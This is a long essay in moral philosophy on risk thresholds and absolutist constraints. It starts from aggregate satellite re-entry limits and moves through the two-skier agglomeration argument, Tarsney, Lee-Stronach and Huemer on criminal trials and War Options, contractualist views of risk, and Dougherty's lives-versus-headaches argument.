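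A limit on each satellite treats satellites equally, but it allows an operator with 10,000 satellites to impose 10,000 times as much risk as an operator with one. The case for limiting the total is that people on the ground are exposed to all the satellites together. If 100,000 satellites a year re-entered at exactly the present limit, they would cause an expected ten casualties a year. A limit on the total would also give operators a reason to reduce the risk from a satellite that already meets the individual limit, for instance by steering it into an empty part of the ocean. The FCC has tried something similar for collision risk. When it approved part of SpaceX's second-generation constellation in 2022, it set a condition of 100 "object years" to manage the aggregate risk.

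Regulators could combine the two by doing for satellites what the British authority did for Concorde. If they accepted 0.1 expected casualties a year and assumed 9,800 re-entries, an equal split would limit each satellite to a risk of about one in 98,000, roughly ten times stricter than the present rule. Expected casualties add up exactly, so double counting would not waste any of the budget. Under the FAA's assumptions about debris, a Starlink satellite has a risk of about one in 23,000 and would exceed the limit, so SpaceX and the regulators would have to establish what actually survives re-entry.

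The harder part would be choosing how many satellites to assume, because operators can keep adding them, whereas an aircraft's failure conditions are largely settled once its design is finished. Regulators would have to tighten the limit as constellations grew, and thousands of satellites built to the older limit would already be in orbit.

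## Two skiers: the argument that risk thresholds conflict with agglomeration

A regulator can limit the risk from each satellite without claiming that the total risk is acceptable. Moral philosophers have less freedom, because anyone who thinks each of several acts is permissible seems committed to thinking a person may do them all. Philosophers call this inference agglomeration. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that the risk-threshold view conflicts with it.

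Their example starts with a single skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be trying to kill them, or he may have no idea anyone is below. The person with the rifle accepts a theory that permits killing a murderer to save his victims but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person, even one about to kill ten people by accident. Suppose the risk threshold t is 5% and the skier has a 4% chance of being innocent. The risk is below the threshold and the shot saves ten lives, so shooting him is permissible.

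Now suppose that a second skier, on another path, is about to cause a second avalanche that will kill ten other people. He also has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the first. Shooting him is permissible for the same reason. But if the agent shoots both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%,

which is above the threshold.

Choosing a different threshold does not remove the conflict. If two independent acts each have a risk of r, their joint risk is 2r − r², which is larger than r unless r is 0 or 1. For any threshold between 0 and 1, two acts just below it can therefore have a joint risk above it.

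The joint risk does depend on whether the skiers' innocence is independent, though. If they are friends who planned the day together, they may both be murderers or both be innocent, and the joint risk could be as low as 4%. It stays within 5% only if there is at least a 75% chance that one skier is innocent given that the other is.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes a stronger version, in which the agent ought to shoot each skier. The agent then has a duty to fire each shot and a duty not to fire both. Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018) reports that Jackson and Smith call this an "especially implausible kind of moral dilemma". If each shot were only permissible, the agent could stay within the limit by shooting one skier and letting the other avalanche happen.

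Some absolutists would reject the example. Huemer points out that Anscombe and Robert Nozick, among others, would permit killing an innocent person who threatens other people's lives. But the argument can be made without skiers. In Lee-Stronach's version, a doctor who believes that harming a patient is always wrong has two patients to treat, each with a small chance of reacting badly to the drug. The risk to each is below the threshold, but the chance of harming at least one is above it.

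### The argument in five premises

With the same numbers, the argument has five premises:

1. An act that saves enough lives is permissible if its own risk of wrongful killing is below 5%, whatever else the agent does.
2. Each shot saves ten lives at a risk of 4%, whether or not the agent fires the other.
3. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, then doing both is permissible.
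4. Any option with a risk above 5% of at least one wrongful killing is wrong, even if the option is a combination of acts.
5. Shooting both skiers has a risk of 7.84%.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that each shot is permissible whether or not the agent fires the other, so by premise 3 the agent may shoot both. Premises 4 and 5 imply that shooting both is wrong. Premises 2 and 5 only describe the case, so anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction must reject premise 1, 3 or 4.

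A defender of thresholds could reject premise 4 by applying the limit to single acts and ignoring combinations. Jackson and Smith answer this objection with a case in which the agent is such a good shot that one bullet could kill both skiers. Firing it seems to be a single act, and its risk is 7.84%, which is over the limit. Applying the limit only to single acts would therefore permit the agent to shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

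### Why "whether or not" matters

Premise 3 is Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", applied to permissible acts. Without the words "whether or not", the premise would be false. Huemer shows this with the example of Susan, who has to defuse a bomb. Cutting either the red wire or the blue wire alone makes the bomb safe, but cutting both sets it off and kills several people, including Susan. So she may cut either wire, but not both.

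The clause rules out this counterexample. If Susan cuts the blue wire, she must leave the red one alone, so it isn't true that she may cut the red wire whether or not she cuts the blue.

The two shots don't interact in this way, because shooting the second skier doesn't change the chance that the first is innocent or the number of people the first shot saves. A defender of thresholds could still reject premise 1 and say that the first shot uses up most of a 5% allowance, so the second is no longer permissible. This is a joint limit on a series of acts, and Huemer tests such a limit on criminal trials. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch instead apply the limit separately to each person at risk.

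Huemer finds the reverse problem in theories that give one kind of good absolute priority over another. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, would be worse than losing any quantity of lesser goods. Suppose that someone who holds this view has $20,000 to give away. The money could greatly improve the lives of many poor people, or it could support two artists who need $10,000 each. With support, each artist has an independent 4% chance of producing a masterpiece, and a masterpiece takes priority only if its probability is above 5%. Considered alone, each gift to an artist is wrong, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the two gifts together have a 7.84% chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so they take priority over any amount of help for the poor, and making both is right. The conflict therefore comes from combining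 absolute priority with a probability threshold, and is not specific to killing.

Every defence of the threshold has a drawback. Rejecting premise 1 means the agent may have to let the second group die because of the risk already taken to save the first. Rejecting premise 3 means two acts can each be right regardless of the other and still be wrong together. Rejecting premise 4 means explaining why one bullet is worse than two. According to Tarsney, Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008), a three-page reply to Jackson and Smith, defends a version of the threshold view. Its defence must therefore have one of these drawbacks.

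### A threshold of 50% from stochastic dominance

Tarsney begins his own defence with the complaint that any particular threshold is arbitrary. He derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle for choosing between uncertain options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

He illustrates this with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads. But both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, and only the Tails ticket can pay $2. The Tails ticket therefore dominates, and it is hard to see any reason to choose the Heads ticket.

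In Tarsney's moral example, I have tickets to a big game but may have promised to help my friend Petunia paint her house at the same time, and I can't contact her to ask. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to me and painting is worth 5. Tarsney represents an absolute duty by giving a kept promise a value of +∞ and a broken one a value of −∞. If there is a 50% chance that I promised, the options compare like this:

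| Chance of a value of at least | Painting | Game |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| +∞ | 50% | 0% |

Painting is always at least as likely as the game to reach any given value, and sometimes more likely, so it dominates and I ought to help Petunia. If the chance of a promise is 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, compared with 49% for painting. Neither option then dominates, so this principle doesn't rule out going to the game. The threshold is therefore 50%.

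The threshold falls if I am unsure whether I will enjoy the game. Suppose there is a one in three chance that my team loses, which would make the game worth −10. At a 40% chance of a promise, the game has a 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% chance of being worth 20. Painting can match that, so the threshold is 40%.

This gives a reason for a particular number, but the number is very high for serious wrongs. The principle would allow a judge to punish a defendant who had a 49% chance of being innocent, and it would set the same limit for killing as for white lies. Tarsney acknowledges both problems. He points out that avoiding dominated options may be only one requirement among several, so a deontologist could argue for a lower threshold on other grounds. But the deontologist would have to use those grounds to explain the lower number.

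The derivation also assumes that keeping a promise is worth more than the game. The value need not be infinite, and Tarsney points out that the argument works just as well if keeping a promise is worth 9,001 and breaking one −9,001. But if keeping a promise only avoids a wrong, painting is worth 5 whether or not I promised. The game then has a better chance than painting of being worth 20 unless the promise is certain, so painting dominates only at 100%, which is Maximal Risk Tolerance again. The assumption seems even less natural for the skiers, because someone who refrains from shooting an innocent skier has avoided a terrible wrong but has not obviously achieved something better than saving ten lives. Tarsney reports that this assumption is unnecessary if the agent is also uncertain enough about other things that affect the value of every option, and that the threshold can then be close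 to zero.

Having a reason to choose any particular threshold doesn't remove the conflict with agglomeration. With a 50% threshold, the agent would be allowed to shoot both skiers, but 17 such shots would have a joint risk just over 50%.

### Judging each choice separately

Tarsney rejects premise 4 to remove the conflict. Under the principle he calls Minimalism, the agent evaluates each choice by its own risks, and there is no separate risk limit for a combination of choices. If each shot is permissible, and permissions of this kind combine, then shooting both is permissible too, regardless of the 7.84% combined risk.

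His reason is that deontologists already judge choices one at a time. They typically hold that I should not tell a lie now even if lying is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. So a constraint doesn't require me to minimise my violations over a lifetime. This supports Minimalism only up to a point. The person who refuses to lie won't commit a definite wrong as a means of preventing others. Someone who holds back the second shot to limit the total risk commits no such wrong, so a deontologist could refuse to lie and still care about the risk of the whole plan.

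Tarsney replies that the agent still makes two choices in the single-bullet case. He compares it to a machine with four buttons. The red button sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, the green one steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, the yellow one does both, and the blue one does neither. Pressing yellow takes one movement, but it settles two moral questions. Similarly, an agent who can decide each skier's fate separately makes two choices, however many bullets the agent fires.

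This answer fails if the agent can only shoot both skiers or neither. The agent then faces a single choice with a risk of 7.84%, and so must let twenty people die. If the agent could also have shot the skiers separately, firing the same bullet would be permissible. The risk and the number of lives saved are the same in both cases, which differ only in an ability the agent doesn't use. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive, but he thinks absolutists have to accept something at least as bad.

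To show why, he describes a series of cases, each hard to distinguish morally from the one before:

- One person takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
- A thousand people each take such a risk, independently and with different lives at stake.
- One person takes all 1,000 risks in the course of her life.
- She takes them all at once by pressing 1,000 buttons. (Tarsney makes her an alien with a thousand fingers.)
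- She uses a master button that has the same effect as pressing all the others.
- There is only the master button, so she makes a single choice.
- The risks are linked, so that pressing it is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people.
- She knows the names of the ten.

In the last case she kills ten known innocent people to save 10,000, which an absolutist forbids. An absolutist who permits the first case must therefore draw a line at one of the later cases. Drawing it at the third would mean that one person may take a risk that is forbidden to another who has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget". Tarsney finds this implausible. He prefers to draw the line where 1,000 choices become one, which is also where the line falls under Minimalism.

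From the second case on, the expected number of innocent deaths is ten. Linking the risks changes how the deaths depend on one another, but it raises the chance of at least one death only from about 99.996% to 100%. An absolutist who first objects when the risks are linked has to explain why an increase of about 0.004 percentage points matters so much.

### Rules that compare the available options

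In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach asks which absolutist theories face this problem. His main target is what he calls Option Absolutism, the view that an act's own possible outcomes and their probabilities determine whether it is absolutely wrong, whatever the alternatives are. The risk-threshold view is an example.

He proves that no such theory can meet all four of these conditions: it gives a verdict on every act, it permits some acts that might violate a constraint, it absolutely forbids some acts that are not certain to violate one, and its verdict on the same conduct doesn't depend on whether someone describes it as one plan or as several acts. The proof also assumes that the moral features of one act don't affect the value of another. The proof generalizes the skier argument. If each of many small risks is permissible and redescribing them changes nothing, the plan that contains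 them all is permissible. But enough small risks add up to a plan that the theory forbids. The result also covers fixed limits on other measures of risk, such as expected harm or variance.

Fixed limits also cause problems when every option exceeds them. If an agent must choose between options with risks of 6% and 60%, a 5% limit forbids both, even when the 6% option is better in one respect and worse in none.

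Lee-Stronach finds two rules that avoid these problems by comparing options. Under the first, a lexicographic rule, the agent picks the option with the highest expected value in terms of right and wrong, and considers how much good each option does only to break ties. This rule has no fixed threshold, so adopting it means rejecting premises 1 and 4.

This rule has a serious drawback, as Lee-Stronach acknowledges, because the slightest difference in expected rightness outweighs any amount of good. If the only question of right and wrong is whether the agent kills an innocent skier, shooting carries a 4% risk and not shooting carries none, so the agent must let the ten people die. In practice the rule is close to Zero Risk Tolerance, since it permits a risk only when no other option has higher expected rightness. Driving a friend to the airport would be wrong if staying at home were less likely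 to kill a pedestrian and no other duty were involved.

An absolutist could avoid this by counting the prevention of murder as a matter of right and wrong too. Suppose that stopping a murderous skier counts as +1 and killing an innocent one as −10. The expected value of each shot is then 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.56, and firing both shots has an expected value of 1.12, so both are permissible. But stopping 11 murderers would then outweigh the certain killing of an innocent person, which a constraint against killing the innocent is supposed to rule out.

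The second rule places an upper bound on the value of doing good when it competes with doing right. Suppose that killing an innocent person has a value of −100, and that the value of saving lives approaches 5 but never reaches it, however many people the agent saves. A risk p of killing an innocent person then has an expected value of −100p, so no amount of good can justify a risk of 5% or more. This gives the original threshold without a separate rule.

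The skiers still pose a problem for this rule. Suppose that saving ten people is worth 4.5 and saving twenty is worth 4.9. Subtracting 4 for the risk of each shot, either shot alone has a value of 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, so it is permissible. Both together have a value of 4.9 − 8 = −3.1, so firing both is wrong. These verdicts are consistent because premise 1 does not hold under the rule. Whether one shot is permissible now depends on whether the agent fires the other. But this means that the second group dies because the agent has already saved the first. After the first rescue, saving ten more people adds only 0.4, which is too little to justify a 4% risk.

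Applying the bound to each shot separately would permit both, since each would be worth 0.5. A single bullet that killed both skiers would still be worth −3.1, so the number of bullets would matter again. Lee-Stronach's thesis acknowledges that the approach needs a principled way to decide whether to evaluate single acts or sequences.

The bounded rule also conflicts with separability, the principle that we can ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect when we compare its outcomes. The first ten people are safe whether or not the agent fires the second shot, yet their rescue reduces the value of saving the others. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that this conflict is hard to avoid, because under modest assumptions separability is incompatible with the view that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another.

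Lee-Stronach accepts this implication and argues that deontologists have independent reasons to reject separability in morality. He cites Kant's view that happiness has value only on the condition of a good will. If I torture a child to make others happy, their happiness may count for little because of how I produced it. This is a reason to discount benefits that come from a wrong, but it doesn't explain why, in the skier case, saving the second ten people should count for less because the first ten are safe.

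### Finite weights and what an absolutist gives up

Huemer proposes dropping absolute priority. If the certainty of violating a constraint gives a reason of weight W against an act, then a probability p of violating it gives a reason of weight p × W. The agent compares this weight with the good the act would do.

Suppose that one wrongful killing counts as much as 100 lives saved. A 4% risk of a wrongful killing then counts as 4 lives, and each shot saves 10, so the agent may fire. For both shots together, the expected number of wrongful killings is 0.08, which counts as 8 lives, compared with 20 saved. The agent may therefore fire both shots, whether with one bullet or two. The answer would not change if the skiers were friends, because expected numbers add up whether or not the risks are independent.

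This rejects premises 1 and 4, because no level of risk is acceptable or unacceptable in itself. A 0.1% risk would be wrong if the act did almost no good, and a 50% risk could be right if the act saved more than 50 lives.

An absolutist who accepts finite weights gives up the claim that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. If W is 100 lives, the agent may kill a person who is certainly innocent to save 101 others. In Tarsney's series of cases, the ten killings together weigh 1,000 lives, so the agent may kill ten named people to save 10,000. Raising W only raises the number of lives that must be saved to justify a killing. Lee-Stronach proves more generally that no theory can at once maximise expected value, treat the values of different moral features as independent, and keep an absolute constraint.

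The remaining view is close to threshold deontology, with W as the level of stakes at which a violation that is certain to occur becomes permissible. Huemer thinks this view is enough, because it lets justice and individual rights outweigh other goods except in extreme circumstances and he sees no clear evidence for the stricter view. Tarsney, however, thinks a theory with finite weights loses most of what is distinctive about deontology, and gives up the simplicity of both utilitarianism and absolutism to fit some doubtful intuitions.

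Someone also has to choose W, and the choice can decide whether the agent shoots. If W is 300 lives instead of 100, a 4% risk has a weight of 12 lives, so the agent must let both avalanches happen, although each shot would save ten people and would have a 96% chance of killing a murderer.

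## Criminal trials: limits over a series of acts and limits for each person

A court system takes the same kind of risk thousands of times a year. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Huemer uses this ban to test risk thresholds because it is much less controversial than a ban on shooting an innocent skier.

If the ban on punishing innocent people requires certainty of guilt, courts can never punish anyone. If it allows some doubt, a system that tries enough people will almost certainly punish somebody innocent. Suppose a country's courts convict 10,000 people a year, each with an independent 1% chance of being innocent. On average, the courts punish 100 innocent people a year, and the chance that they punish none is practically zero. Huemer argues that if it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, it also seems wrong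 to set up a system that one knows will punish some.

A defender of risk thresholds can respond by limiting the risk of all the trials together, or by limiting the risk to each person.

### One limit for all the trials

A limit on all the trials together is a joint chance constraint, with the threshold t as the risk budget. It would stop the agent from shooting the second skier after the first. Huemer presents this as an approximation of Patrick Hawley's view in *Moral Absolutism Defended*.

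Huemer objects that the idea would close almost any court system in a large society, even if it may seem sensible for two shots. He imagines courts that convict only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold t. If t is 5%, that is one chance in 20,000. If every conviction carries that risk and the errors are independent, the joint risk passes 5% at the 1,026th conviction. After a million convictions, the expected number of innocent people punished is 50.

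A higher threshold barely helps, because the limit for each trial rises with it. Boole's inequality guarantees that the budget covers 1,000 convictions whatever t is, but it doesn't cover many more. To keep the joint risk within 5% over a million convictions, the courts would need to be certain enough of each defendant's guilt that the chance of error was about one in 20 million.

The joint risk would be lower if wrongful convictions occurred together. Suppose every court relied on the same laboratory test, which had a one in 20,000 chance of being worthless, and there were no other errors. The chance of any wrongful conviction would stay at one in 20,000 even after a million trials. But if the test were worthless, all million convicted people might be innocent. The expected number of innocent people punished would again be 50, yet a joint limit would permit this system and forbid the one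 with scattered errors.

### Whose convictions count

A joint limit also needs a rule about whose acts it covers. If it covers everyone's, each jury has to consider the risks that all the earlier juries took. The standard of proof would rise towards certainty as trials accumulated, so evidence that was enough to convict in January might not be enough in December. A person might also be forbidden to do something because a stranger took a risk the day before. Huemer also asks whether acts that one knows will happen later count. If they do, even the first jury must allow for the risks that all the later juries will take.

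If the limit covers only a person's own acts, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. With a 5% threshold, a jury that has never convicted anyone needs to be 95% sure of guilt. A jury that has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent may now take a risk of only (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 1.04%, so it needs to be almost 99% sure. This is the same formula as for a vehicle's remaining risk budget.

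Huemer adds that members of the same jury could need different levels of certainty, depending on which juries they had served on before. If verdicts had to be unanimous, the most experienced juror would in effect set the standard. A professional judge whose convictions each carried a 1% chance of error could convict only five people in a whole career. The earlier cases that a juror or judge has decided have no bearing on whether the next defendant is guilty.

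### A limit on the court system as a whole

A natural reply is that jurors don't have risk budgets of their own. The limit could instead apply to the institution that sets the standard of proof, and jurors would only have to follow it. Every defendant would then face the same standard, whoever was on the jury.

This answers the objection about juries but not the one about numbers. The court system's chance of punishing at least one innocent person is still close to 100%, so a 5% limit forbids the system. Lawmakers could instead limit the share of convicted people who are innocent, perhaps to one in 100. But they would then be accepting a known number of wrongful punishments in return for less crime, which is the kind of exchange an absolute ban is supposed to exclude. They would also have to decide what counts as one institution, because if each court system had its own risk budget, a country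 could double its total by splitting its courts in two.

Lee-Stronach treats a policy as a higher-level description of many single acts. His proof that fixed thresholds lead to contradictions assumes that the policy has no moral features beyond those of the acts. A defender of fixed thresholds could say that only one level of description matters, or that some moral features appear only at the level of the policy. He cites Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* for the view that moral features can emerge at different levels. For instance, a court system might show respect for the innocent through its right of appeal, which no single verdict can provide. Lee-Stronach replies that the choice of level or of new features must not be ad hoc. For the courts, the defender also has to say how many wrongful convictions a policy may produce and still count as respectful.

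Another reply depends on the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it. According to an AI-generated summary of their paper, Aboodi and colleagues argue that a punishment policy's mistakes are foreseen but not intended, so they do not violate the constraint as long as the evidence against each defendant meets the threshold.

Another of Huemer's cases helps show why the proviso is essential. A pilot bombs a city full of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. He says he didn't intend to harm the innocent, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a combatant. Huemer thinks this defence must fail. The pilot meant to harm those people and had good reason to believe they were innocent. A court also means to harm the people it punishes, but unlike the pilot, it has good evidence against each of them. The reply therefore needs a limit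 that applies to each person individually.

### A limit on the risk to each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that the threshold view can avoid Jackson and Smith's dilemma if the constraint is based on what an individual is entitled to object to. A defendant can object that the evidence against him is weak, but he has no complaint of his own if the court convicted somebody else yesterday on similar evidence. According to the AI-generated summary of the paper, rights belong to persons and not to groups, so the chance that at least one member of a group is innocent has no moral weight of its own.

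The underlying idea is the separateness of persons. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, traces one version to C. S. Lewis, who imagined two people with equally painful toothaches. Neither person feels twice the pain of one toothache, although it is tempting to add the two pains together. An individualist can treat risk in the same way. When courts convict 10,000 people, each with a 1% chance of innocence, at least one of them is almost certainly innocent, but each defendant's chance of innocence is still only 1%.

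With a limit of 5% for each person, the courts may therefore convict all 10,000. The agent may shoot both skiers, whether with one bullet or two. Individualism thus gives a reason for ignoring the combined risk, while a defender who simply restricts the limit to single acts lacks that reason.

Huemer points out that the conflict also arises when both acts endanger the same person. Suppose a defendant faces two unrelated charges and has an independent 4% chance of being innocent of each. Either conviction alone is within the 5% limit, but if the court convicts him of both, the chance that he suffers at least one undeserved punishment is 7.84%. Trials with several charges are common, so a theory of punishment has to account for them, though Huemer allows that the conflict may seem less troubling here because such cases are rarer than cases with different people.

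The limit could cover everything the courts do to one person, just as a planner in the flight example could give each village its own budget. But habitual criminals would then become harder to convict after each conviction. After a conviction with a 4% chance of error, the next jury would have to be almost 99% sure of the person's guilt.

### Three ways to end a war

Huemer's main objection to the limit for each person is a case he calls War Options. Joe is fighting in a just war, where killing an enemy combatant violates nobody's rights but killing a non-combatant does. He can end the war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

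- He can shoot the brother of the enemy leader, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
- He can bomb a building that contains 500 people. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and a 90% chance that all are combatants.
- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city contains a million innocent people.

Suppose that the limit for each person is 10%.

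| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person of a wrongful death | Chance of at least one wrongful death | Expected wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Only the brother's risk is above the limit, so the limit forbids Joe to shoot him but allows the other tactics. If Joe has to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a random city, he must destroy the city. A lower limit doesn't help, because the computer can choose from a longer list. With a limit of 0.1%, Joe could destroy one of 1,000 towns at random but could not shoot a man who had a 0.11% chance of being innocent.

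A joint limit of 10% would rule out destroying a city, since that is certain to kill innocent people. But it would still forbid shooting the brother and allow bombing the building. Of the three measures in the table, only the expected number of wrongful deaths gives the ranking Huemer finds intuitive, with shooting the brother as the least bad tactic and destroying a city as the worst. His proposal to give each constraint a finite weight also uses this measure. *In Dubious Battle*, on the ethics of killing under uncertainty, also rejects thresholds in favour of a broader decision theory.

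A defender of the limit for each person could add a rule against any policy that is certain to violate many people's rights, but would then need a way to distinguish the missile from the court system, which is also certain to do so.

Joe knows that the people in whichever city the missile hits are innocent, while a court has strong evidence that each person it punishes is guilty. The limit could therefore apply to the probability that a person is innocent, given that the act harms him. That probability is 1% for each convicted defendant and 100% for each victim of the missile. This fits the summary's proviso about the evidence in each case, and it seems to be the best answer Aboodi and colleagues could give to the random-city case.

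But the revised limit can only cover intended harm. If a driver accidentally kills a pedestrian, the pedestrian is almost certainly innocent, so without that restriction the limit would forbid driving. The revised limit also doesn't change the result in the building case. The 500 people there have a 10% chance of being innocent, compared with 10.1% for the brother, so Joe still has to bomb them and spare him.

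Any sharp threshold has part of this problem, since some case will always fall just above it. But the limit also ignores how many people are in danger, at least until the agent considers the consequences of the acts that pass it. Lewis took a similar view of pain, concluding that once one person suffers as much as a person can, the universe contains all the suffering it can. Steuwer, who defends the separateness of persons, thinks this takes the idea to an extreme.

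### Before or after the victims are known

Contractualists have a related dispute about risk. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists often apply this test by comparing the strongest individual complaint against each option. *Ex ante* contractualists base the complaints on each person's prospects before the act, while *ex post* contractualists base them on how people fare in the outcome.

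Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, explains the difference with cases from Michael Otsuka. A government has to stop a deadly pathogen. One method will cause Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, to lose his leg. The other releases a cloud of dust over California that will kill exactly one of its 40 million residents. If each Californian's complaint is only about a one in 40 million risk of death, Bob's complaint is much stronger, and the government should choose the dust. Steuwer finds this answer intuitively wrong.

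Adding up the 40 million small complaints would avoid it, but contractualists have a reason not to. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is getting painful electric shocks, and helping him requires interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If complaints added up, the complaints of enough annoyed viewers could outweigh his.

Otsuka varies how the Californian dies. In the case above, which he calls Dust, the victim has a gene that makes the dust fatal. In Wheel, a roulette wheel picks the victim at random. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and fires with a probability of one in 40 million. All three cases have an expected death toll of one, but because the guns fire independently, the chance that anybody dies in Guns is only about 63%.

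Steuwer proposes weighing each complaint by the objective chance of harm to a person whose identity is already settled. In Dust, one particular Californian is certain to die, though the government doesn't know who. That person's complaint counts in full, so the government should choose the method that causes Bob to lose his leg. In Wheel, nobody's fate is settled beforehand, so each complaint is tiny, and Steuwer accepts that the government may endanger the Californians.

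His view therefore implies two different answers about the random city. If the computer uses a truly random process, the case is like Wheel, and each resident has a 10% chance of death, which is no worse than before. If the computer runs an ordinary program whose output is already determined, the case is like Dust, and the people in the doomed city have a full complaint. It is hard to believe that the strength of their complaint could depend on the type of random number generator.

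Steuwer's view creates a problem for the individualist defence of criminal courts. Whether a defendant committed the crime is settled before the trial begins, and the 1% chance of innocence reflects only what the jury doesn't know. The trials are therefore like Dust. Among the 10,000 people convicted, the 100 or so who are innocent are certain to suffer a punishment they don't deserve, and each has a full complaint. A contractualist could still defend the courts by pointing to the complaints of people who would become victims of crime if there were no courts. Someone who accepts Anscombe's ban can't use this defence, because the ban applies whatever the benefits.

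Not knowing who would be killed also creates a problem for constraints against killing. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post about Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases*, starts with the familiar claim that it is wrong to push one person off a footbridge to stop a train from killing two others. In Kowalczyk's version, all three people are inside suitcases, and nobody knows which of them is on the bridge. If each is equally likely to be in any of the three positions, pushing the suitcase reduces everyone's risk of death from two in three to one in three. Nobody seems to have a reason to object beforehand, although the push is certain to kill an innocent person.

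The blogger thinks deontologists have no plausible reply. Steuwer's distinction suggests one, since the person on the bridge is already a particular individual who will certainly die if the agent pushes. But the same is true of the two people on the track if the agent doesn't push, so the deontologist still has to explain why one complaint against the push outweighs two against letting the train continue.

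*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that contractualists should judge risky acts ex post instead. The random city is then much easier to condemn, because somebody will certainly have a complaint about a wrongful death. The difficulty comes when the harm is uncertain because, according to Zameska, the ex post version considers the full value of an outcome however unlikely it is. The brother's possible innocence would then count as heavily as the certain innocence of people in the cities. Ordinary activities would be hard to justify too. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that really avoid adding up harms work only in a few odd cases. Applied to everyday conduct that puts others at some risk, they would rule out all action.

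Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount complaints by the chance that the harm doesn't occur. They would rank the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and give each place in the ranking a complaint. In Guns, the worst-off Californian has a 63% chance of dying, the second worst-off 26% and the third 8%.

The chance that the worst-off person is harmed is the chance that at least one person is harmed, which is what a joint limit restricts. Comparing only the strongest complaints therefore gives the same results as a joint limit in War Options. Destroying the city, where the chance is 100%, is wrong under this comparison, but bombing the building is still slightly better than shooting the brother. The strongest complaint against the court system also becomes almost as serious as a certain wrongful punishment. Adding up the chances for every place in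 the ranking would give the expected number of victims, which is one in Guns and 50 for the building. That would put the three tactics in Huemer's order, but the football viewers would then outweigh the man in the transmitter room.

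## Repeating a small risk for a small benefit

The skier and court examples involve grave harms and large benefits, but most risks that people impose on each other are tiny and bring tiny benefits. Driving a friend to the airport saves her a subway ride and slightly raises her chance of dying that day. Dougherty (2013) argues in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that anyone who permits such risks can't also hold that one life matters more than any number of headaches.

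### One life and a billion headaches

Dougherty starts with a rescuer with enough fuel to reach only one of two islands. On the north island she can save Jones's life, and on the south island she can cure a billion headaches. Most people think she ought to save Jones, however many headaches she could cure instead. Dougherty calls the principle behind this judgement Many-Few: other things being equal, nobody may give small benefits to many people rather than save someone else's life.

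His other principle, Risk Tolerance, permits exposing a person to a negligible risk of death in order to give that same person a small benefit. Under this principle, one may offer a friend a lift or serve a guest raw fish.

To bring the two into conflict, he imagines a victim who has swallowed a poison that causes a headache and then death. The rescuer can bring only one of two antidotes. The reliable one is certain to save the victim's life but leaves the headache. The chancy one prevents death and cures the headache, but has a one in a billion chance of doing nothing. Risk Tolerance permits the chancy antidote. Readers who find the risk too high can choose a smaller number.

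Now suppose that the rescuer finds a different victim every day. Dougherty's argument has eight lines, which reduce to these steps:

1. The rescuer may give the chancy antidote to one person.
2. If she may give it to one person, she may give it to any number of people in turn.
3. If she gives it to enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and the rest will have no headache.
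4. So she may make that outcome nearly certain.
5. If it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is wrong to make it nearly certain.
6. So she may let one person die in order to cure the headaches of 999,999,999 others.

The last step contradicts Many-Few.

A billion doses are too few for step 3, since the chance of at least one death is then only about 63%. With 20 billion, the chance that everyone survives is about two in a billion. The expected number of deaths is then 20, but the chance of exactly 20 is only about 9%. Step 5 therefore has to cover a range of outcomes in which some people die and the others lose their headaches. Many-Few seems to forbid all of these outcomes, so the uncertainty about the number of deaths doesn't damage the argument.

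Alastair Norcross used a similar argument in 1998 to show that enough headaches can be worse than a death. His version relies on ranking outcomes as better or worse, which many deontologists reject as a way to decide what is right. Dougherty's version refers only to what the rescuer is permitted to do.

He doesn't say which principle to give up. If deontologists give up Many-Few, they lose one of their main objections to adding up benefits as utilitarians do, and if they give up Risk Tolerance, they have to forbid sushi, kisses and lifts to the airport. He suspects that both intuitions might be unreliable, because people can't really picture a billion people or tell a one in a billion risk from no risk.

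### Whether repetition makes a risk worse

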